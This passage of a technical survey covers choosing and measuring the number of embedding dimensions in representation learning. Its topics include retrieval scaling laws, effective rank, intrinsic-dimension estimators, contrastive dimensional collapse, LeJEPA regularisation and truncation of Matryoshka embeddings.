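| 32 | 1.28 | not tested |
| 256 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The two columns are not comparable because the model families scale their scores differently. For the BERT model, going from 32 to 256 dimensions achieves most of the reduction in loss that extra dimensions can provide, and going beyond 1,024 hardly helps. The Ettin model gains more from extra dimensions, but its improvement also slows.

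Killingback and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of dimensions covers the common features of text, and that further dimensions help only with rare features, which have little effect on average performance. The test may also understate the benefit of larger embeddings, because 256 random passages contain few convincing distractors. When the researchers ranked the full MS MARCO collection with the BERT models, larger embeddings still did better, though the improvement was less smooth.

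A second formula includes the number of parameters P, in millions:

L(d,P) = A/d^α + B/P^β + δ.

For the Ettin models on the 150 queries, the fit gives A = 2.01, α = 0.505, B = 2.44, β = 0.588 and δ = 0.45. For a model with 149 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions, doubling the dimensions would lower the loss by about 0.018, and doubling the parameters by about 0.043. Extra dimensions can't make up for a model that is too small. A BERT model with 29 million parameters and 8,192 dimensions did worse than the one with 41 million parameters and 256 dimensions.

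The pattern was less regular on searches unlike the training data. Killingback and colleagues tested the models on finding laws that answer legal questions and papers that match a paragraph-long description. Larger embeddings usually helped, but several BERT models got worse at finding papers as the embedding dimension increased. These models were trained partly to reproduce another model's scores, and Killingback and colleagues suspect that larger embeddings let them match those scores too closely. The Ettin models, which were trained without another model's scores, did not show this decline.

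## How to measure the dimensions in use and choose how many to have

The latent dimension d is only an upper limit on how many dimensions a representation uses. Researchers measure the number in use from the variance of the codes in different directions or from the distances between neighbouring codes.

### Effective rank

The variance-based method starts like PCA, with the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d of the covariance matrix of many codes. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, p_i. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) defines the effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

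erank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) use a similar measure, the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

For example, suppose an encoder has eight outputs and its codes have eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The non-zero shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is 2^1.75, or 3.36. The participation ratio is 8²/(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 2.91.

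*IConE* (2026) calculates the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The table shows how each measure changes when faint noise gives each of the four empty dimensions a variance of 0.001.

| Measure | Four dimensions empty | Four dimensions with faint noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 8 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 3.36 | 3.38 |
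| Effective rank from singular values | 3.83 | 4.27 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 2.91 |

The noise adds four to the ordinary rank but has almost no effect on the participation ratio. The two versions of effective rank differ so much that results can't be compared between papers that use different ones.

All these measures are too low when there are few samples. Das and Chaudhari note that 256 random codes with equal variance in 64 dimensions have a participation ratio of only about 51. For n such codes in d dimensions, the ratio is roughly nd/(n + d), so 10,000 codes in 64 dimensions would give about 63.6.

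More data doesn't fix the other limitations. Multiplying one output by 100 lowers the effective rank without changing the information in the code. The measures also count linear dimensions, so an angle coded as its sine and cosine has an effective rank of 2, although its intrinsic dimension is 1. Finally, they count style as well as content. *IConE* describes a variant called LiDAR that addresses this by comparing the variance between images with the variance between views of the same image.

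### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Neighbour-based methods can detect that a curved set has few dimensions. Let T_j be the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour. If the data are spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, a neighbour within distance T_k lies within a fraction t of that distance with probability t^m. The logarithm of T_k/T_j then averages 1/m over the closer neighbours. Levina and Bickel turned this into an estimator in 2004:

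m̂ = (k − 1) / Σ ln(T_k/T_j), where j runs from 1 to k − 1.

Taking the inverse of an average makes the estimate too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 2 for k = 3 and 1.02 for k = 50. Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the formula removes this bias.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. One common version is

m̂ = n / Σ ln(T_2/T_1),

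where the sum runs over all n points. If the logarithm averages 0.1, the estimate is 10. Using only two neighbours means that the data need to be evenly spread only over very short distances, but it makes the method sensitive to noise and to duplicates, for which T_1 is zero.

Both estimators give values that are too low when the dimension is high, as Schulte and Rügamer's tests showed, mainly because even the nearest neighbours are then far away. With a million points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of the centre is about 10^(−6/m) away, which is 0.001 for m = 2 but 0.73 for m = 43. A neighbourhood that large reaches past the edge of the data for most points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^m. Noise raises the estimate at short distances because it varies in every dimension. The estimate therefore depends on k and is worth reporting for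 several values of k.

### Dimensional collapse in contrastive learning

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that contrastive training does not use every available dimension, even though it pushes the codes of different images apart. They trained SimCLR and examined its 128 outputs on new images. About 30 of the singular values had dropped to zero, according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022). This is dimensional collapse, as opposed to complete collapse, in which every input has the same code.

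One cause is strong augmentation, the random alterations that create the views. In a single-layer linear encoder, the weight w on a direction changes at the rate xw, where x is the direction's variance between images minus its variance between views of the same image, both weighted by the loss. If x stays constant, the weight after time t is w(0)e^(xt), so it grows when x is positive and shrinks when x is negative. For example, if the weighted variance is 1 between images and 4 between views, x is −3 and the weight falls to 5% of its starting value in one unit of time.

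Some of this collapse is desirable, because the alterations are meant to make the encoder discard style. But the encoder can also lose content if the alterations change that content more than it varies between images. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) also finds that collapse depends on the strength and number of the alterations.

The other cause operates even when the alterations are mild. In a linear encoder with two layers, training tends to align the layers, so that each direction has one strength in the first layer and one in the second. If both strengths equal s, they grow at the rate xs³, so s becomes very large at time 1/(2xs(0)²). With x = 1, this happens at time 50 for a direction that starts at 0.1 and at time 5,000 for one that starts at 0.01. By time 50, the weaker direction has grown only from 0.01 to about 0.01005. Once the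 encoder can solve the matching test using the stronger directions, little makes the weaker ones grow. In a single layer, both directions would have grown by the same factor.

This biases deep networks toward low-rank solutions, even though no term in the objective favors them. The calculation is for linear networks, so it shows how collapse can happen but not how much of SimCLR's collapse it explains.

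### Projection heads

Most contrastive methods place a small network, called a projection head or projector, between the encoder and the loss during training, then discard it. Jing and colleagues compared linear classifiers on SimCLR representations of ImageNet. Accuracy was 66.5% when SimCLR was trained with a nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 51.5% with none.

Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, conclude that rank is lost mainly in the last layer before the loss function. That layer is discarded if it is part of a projector, but otherwise it belongs to the encoder. They found that the singular values of the encoder's outputs fell off sharply when there was no projector. Penalising uneven weights only in the last layer improved SimCLR's accuracy by more than one percentage point on a 100-class subset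 of ImageNet, and worked better than an earlier method that applied a similar penalty to every layer.

Jing and colleagues proposed DirectCLR, which has no trained projector and applies the loss to only some of the encoder's outputs. The other outputs still carry learned features, because shortcut connections in the network pass information from earlier layers to all the outputs. DirectCLR outperformed SimCLR when SimCLR used a linear projector, but not when it used a nonlinear one.

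In a contrastive system, the encoder and the projector each have an output dimension to choose. Collapse in the projector's output may not harm the encoder's representation, which is the one people use.

### Unused dimensions in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder can switch a dimension off. If the encoder gives that dimension a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, its penalty is zero and it carries only noise, which the decoder learns to ignore. Ideally, training switches a dimension off when using it would increase the loss, as with the third component in the reverse water-filling example.

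Effective rank counts these unused dimensions if it is computed from sampled codes. An unused dimension has a variance of 1, and so does one that carries 2 bits, with 15/16 of the variance coming from its means and 1/16 from its noise. If ten dimensions carry 2 bits each and 54 are unused, the sampled codes have an effective rank of 64, but the means have an effective rank of at most ten. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) used the means instead, and counted a dimension as active if the variance of its mean across inputs exceeded 0.01.

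If a designer sets d high and relies on the penalty to limit how many dimensions are used, the number of active dimensions will depend on β and the decoder as well as the data. With the very flexible decoder that Alemi and colleagues tested, for example, the code carried almost no information about the input.

### Objectives that spread the codes

Some training objectives try to prevent collapse directly. Older ones, such as VICReg and Barlow Twins, push the output dimensions to be uncorrelated. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) go further in *LeJEPA*, arguing that the codes should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction.

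Part of their argument is that when a linear predictor is fitted by least squares, the random error in its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ_i. For two dimensions with a total variance of 2, this sum is 2 if each has variance 1, but 10.5 if the variances are 1.9 and 0.1. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that for any uneven spectrum there is some task on which a predictor with a penalty on large weights has more bias than it would with an even spectrum. Das and Chaudhari object that this is a worst case over all possible tasks, and that natural tasks have structure that can make uneven codes better.

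LeJEPA encourages this distribution with a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of codes onto random directions and tests whether each set of projections looks normally distributed with variance 1. Das and Chaudhari found that the penalty is weak in practice. They trained an encoder with 64 outputs on small photographs, and its participation ratio rose from 22.6 after 40 epochs to 40 after 200 epochs.

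The weakness comes from the batch size. If codes occupy only 48 of 64 dimensions, the squared difference between 1 and the variance along a random direction averages about 0.010. With 256 codes in the batch, sampling error alone produces an average of 0.008, so collapsed codes look much like uncollapsed ones. Testing more directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 codes reduces the sampling error to 0.002.

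Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with penalties on the lengths of the codes and the angles between them. This spread the codes more evenly across dimensions, raising the participation ratio to about 50. In a separate experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.0%. Adding a third penalty, which enforces an isotropic Gaussian more strictly by making length independent of direction, reduced accuracy to 80.0%.

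In *UR-JEPA*, Le (2026) rejects the goal of filling every dimension because it conflicts with the manifold hypothesis. Le's penalty instead encourages codes to lie near a set with a chosen, smaller dimension. With 32 projector outputs, UR-JEPA's variances fell by a factor of at least 10,000 after the first 20 to 25 dimensions, while LeJEPA's spectrum was nearly flat. UR-JEPA's accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher than LeJEPA's on ten classes of ImageNet and about the same on three other datasets. Evidently, representations can use quite different numbers of dimensions and be equally useful.

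Full effective rank also doesn't prove that an encoder has recovered d factors. If a shared factor c is standard normal, the outputs c and (c² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so their effective rank is 2 even though they describe only one factor. A two-dimensional Gaussian would require a second factor, which would have to come from style if the views share only one. SIGReg works very well when the number of output dimensions matches the number of factors. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports almost perfect recovery of up to 2,048 factors in simulations with normally distributed factors and a suitable encoder.

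### Looking for an elbow

A simple way to choose d is to plot error or accuracy against d and look for an elbow, the point where the curve flattens. For PCA, one spectrum gives the whole curve, but a neural network needs a training run for each point. The method assumes that a few dimensions matter much more than the rest. It worked for the data with eight hidden classes.

Many curves of error against d have no real elbow. If the excess error falls as 1/d, every doubling of d halves it, and the apparent bend depends on the scale of the axes. The scaling law for search describes a curve of this type. Choosing the smallest d that meets a stated accuracy requirement is more defensible than choosing d at an apparent elbow.

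Choosing the number of dimensions at the elbow in reconstruction error can also leave out the content. For the two instruments with a shared signal, the error curve flattens after one dimension, and that dimension holds only the private signal.

### Training wide and reducing afterwards

Gui and colleagues suggest training with a large d, estimating the intrinsic dimension of the resulting codes, and then reducing the codes to about that many dimensions. This needs only one full training run, and the network doesn't have to learn with a narrow output. The method relies on their result that contrastive training adapts to the number of shared dimensions, which holds only under certain conditions.

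Neighbour-based estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to be too low, and even a correct estimate may not give the reduced codes enough dimensions. Codes on a circle, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of one but need two coordinates. If the reduction is linear, the spectrum is a better guide than the intrinsic dimension. It still ranks directions by variance, which may not match their importance to the task, so the designer should test the shortened codes on the task itself.

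### Penalties that empty spare dimensions

Another approach is to add a penalty during training that makes spare dimensions shrink. Shrestha and Fu's sparsity requirement does this for style. For autoencoders, Chen and Fuge propose least volume, which penalises the geometric mean

((σ_1 + η) × (σ_2 + η) × … × (σ_d + η))^(1/d),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of latent dimension i and η is a small constant that keeps the gradients from vanishing. Without η, this is the side of a cube with the same volume as a box whose sides are the standard deviations.

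Penalizing the product of the standard deviations favours flat codes. Standard deviations of 1 and 1 have the same sum as 1.9 and 0.1, so a penalty on the sum wouldn't distinguish them. Their products are 1 and 0.19, so a penalty on the product is lower for the second, flatter pair.

The encoder could make any volume tiny by dividing all its outputs by 1,000, and the decoder could undo this by multiplying by 1,000. Chen and Fuge prevent this by requiring the reconstructions of two codes a distance r apart to be at most Kr apart, usually with K = 1. A dimension with almost no variance then has almost no effect on the reconstruction.

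This limit also makes it safe to remove dimensions. Fixing some of them at their averages increases the reconstruction error by at most K times the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For ten dimensions with standard deviations of 0.01 and K = 1, the increase is at most about 0.03. If the encoder and decoder are linear and reconstruction error is kept at its minimum, least volume reduces to PCA.

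Least volume requires the designer to choose the penalty weight and how much reconstruction error to accept, but not to know m. Like any reconstruction method, it keeps whatever information the decoder needs to reconstruct the data, including style.

### What shortening an embedding costs

People often shorten embeddings after training to save memory and computation, and average results suggest that this does little harm. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) cites work by Takeshita and colleagues in which deleting dimensions at random barely changed average scores for retrieval and classification.

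Loganathan and colleagues shortened embeddings with PCA and checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest. Sentence embeddings from MiniLM, a small language model, have 384 dimensions. When these were cut to 256 dimensions, sentences kept 72% of their neighbours on average. The average fell to 63% at 128 dimensions and 38% at 32.

Search results worsened less at first. On SciFact, the collection of scientific claims, cutting the same model's embeddings to 128 dimensions changed 22% of the queries' neighbours but lowered nDCG@10 by only 0.034. (This score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.) At 32 dimensions, 51% of the neighbours changed and the score fell by 0.192. Replacing a neighbour often does little harm because the new one may be just as relevant.

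Some items lost more neighbours than others. When older word embeddings were reduced from 200 dimensions to 32, words kept an average of 26% to 48% of their neighbours, depending on the embedding method, with a standard deviation across words of about 20 percentage points. Items lost fewer neighbours if more of their squared length lay in the dimensions that PCA kept. They also lost fewer if their ten nearest neighbours were clearly closer than the next twenty, because small changes in distance are then less likely to alter the ranking.

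Both relationships appeared in all eight settings that Loganathan and colleagues tested, though most were modest. It is less clear whether they can predict which searches will fail. On SciFact, queries with very similar documents nearby lost less accuracy at 32 dimensions, but this did not hold on a collection of medical documents searched with a different model.

### Nested embeddings

Matryoshka representation learning, which Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains embeddings so that they can be shortened. It computes the loss separately on several lengths of the embedding, such as the first 64, 128 and 256 numbers, and adds the losses, so the most widely useful information has to come first. A designer still chooses the maximum length, but users can pick a shorter one later without retraining.

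Loganathan and colleagues compared two ways of shortening Nomic v1.5, a 768-dimensional model trained in this way.

| Dimensions kept | Neighbours kept, first numbers only | Neighbours kept, PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 71% | 53% |
| 128 | 60% | 49% |
| 64 | 47% | 42% |

Keeping the first numbers of each embedding worked better than PCA at every length. Part of the difference may come from subtracting the average embedding before PCA, which changes which items are most similar. The special training may also help little when the cut is moderate. Loganathan and colleagues cite a study by Takeshita and colleagues, which found that ordinary embeddings tolerate shortening about as well unless the cut is severe.

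### Choosing the width for each query

A nested embedding still uses the same length for every query by default, but *AdaWidth* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) adjusts the length for each query. It first scores documents with a short prefix of the embedding. If the top results are clearly separated from the rest, the search stops there. Otherwise, it scores the documents again with a longer prefix.

Before this, Yang and Zhao multiply all query and document vectors by one learned rotation matrix R. A rotation doesn't change inner products, so the full-length scores stay the same, but it can move useful information into the first coordinates. Across six retrieval tasks and five encoders, AdaWidth used 55% to 84% fewer dimensions per query than other dimension-reduction methods to reach the same nDCG@10.

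Yang and Zhao also explain how the necessary width depends on the collection. Suppose the chance that a given irrelevant document outscores the relevant one falls as e^(−γw), where w is the width. With N irrelevant documents, about N·e^(−γw) of them will outscore it. To keep the relevant document among the top k results, this number has to be below about k, which requires

w ≥ ln(N/k)/γ.

With γ = 0.05 and k = 10, a million documents need about 230 dimensions and a billion need about 370. Queries with many close competitors have a smaller γ and need more dimensions.

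The measured savings apply to reranking. Every method in Yang and Zhao's comparison reranked the same 500 candidates per query, which an initial search with 64 coordinates had selected. A wider prefix cannot recover a document that this search missed. Storage doesn't shrink in proportion either, because the index has to keep the longer vectors for the queries that need them.

Loganathan and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea without success. They expected queries in sparse regions to be fragile, so they gave those queries 128 dimensions and the others 32, for an average of 80. The nDCG@10 was 0.062 lower than with 80 dimensions for every query. Each extra dimension helps less than the one before, so the queries cut to 32 lost more than the others gained. Yang and Zhao's method is better targeted because it checks the ranking each query has produced, and part of its advantage may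 come from the rotation.
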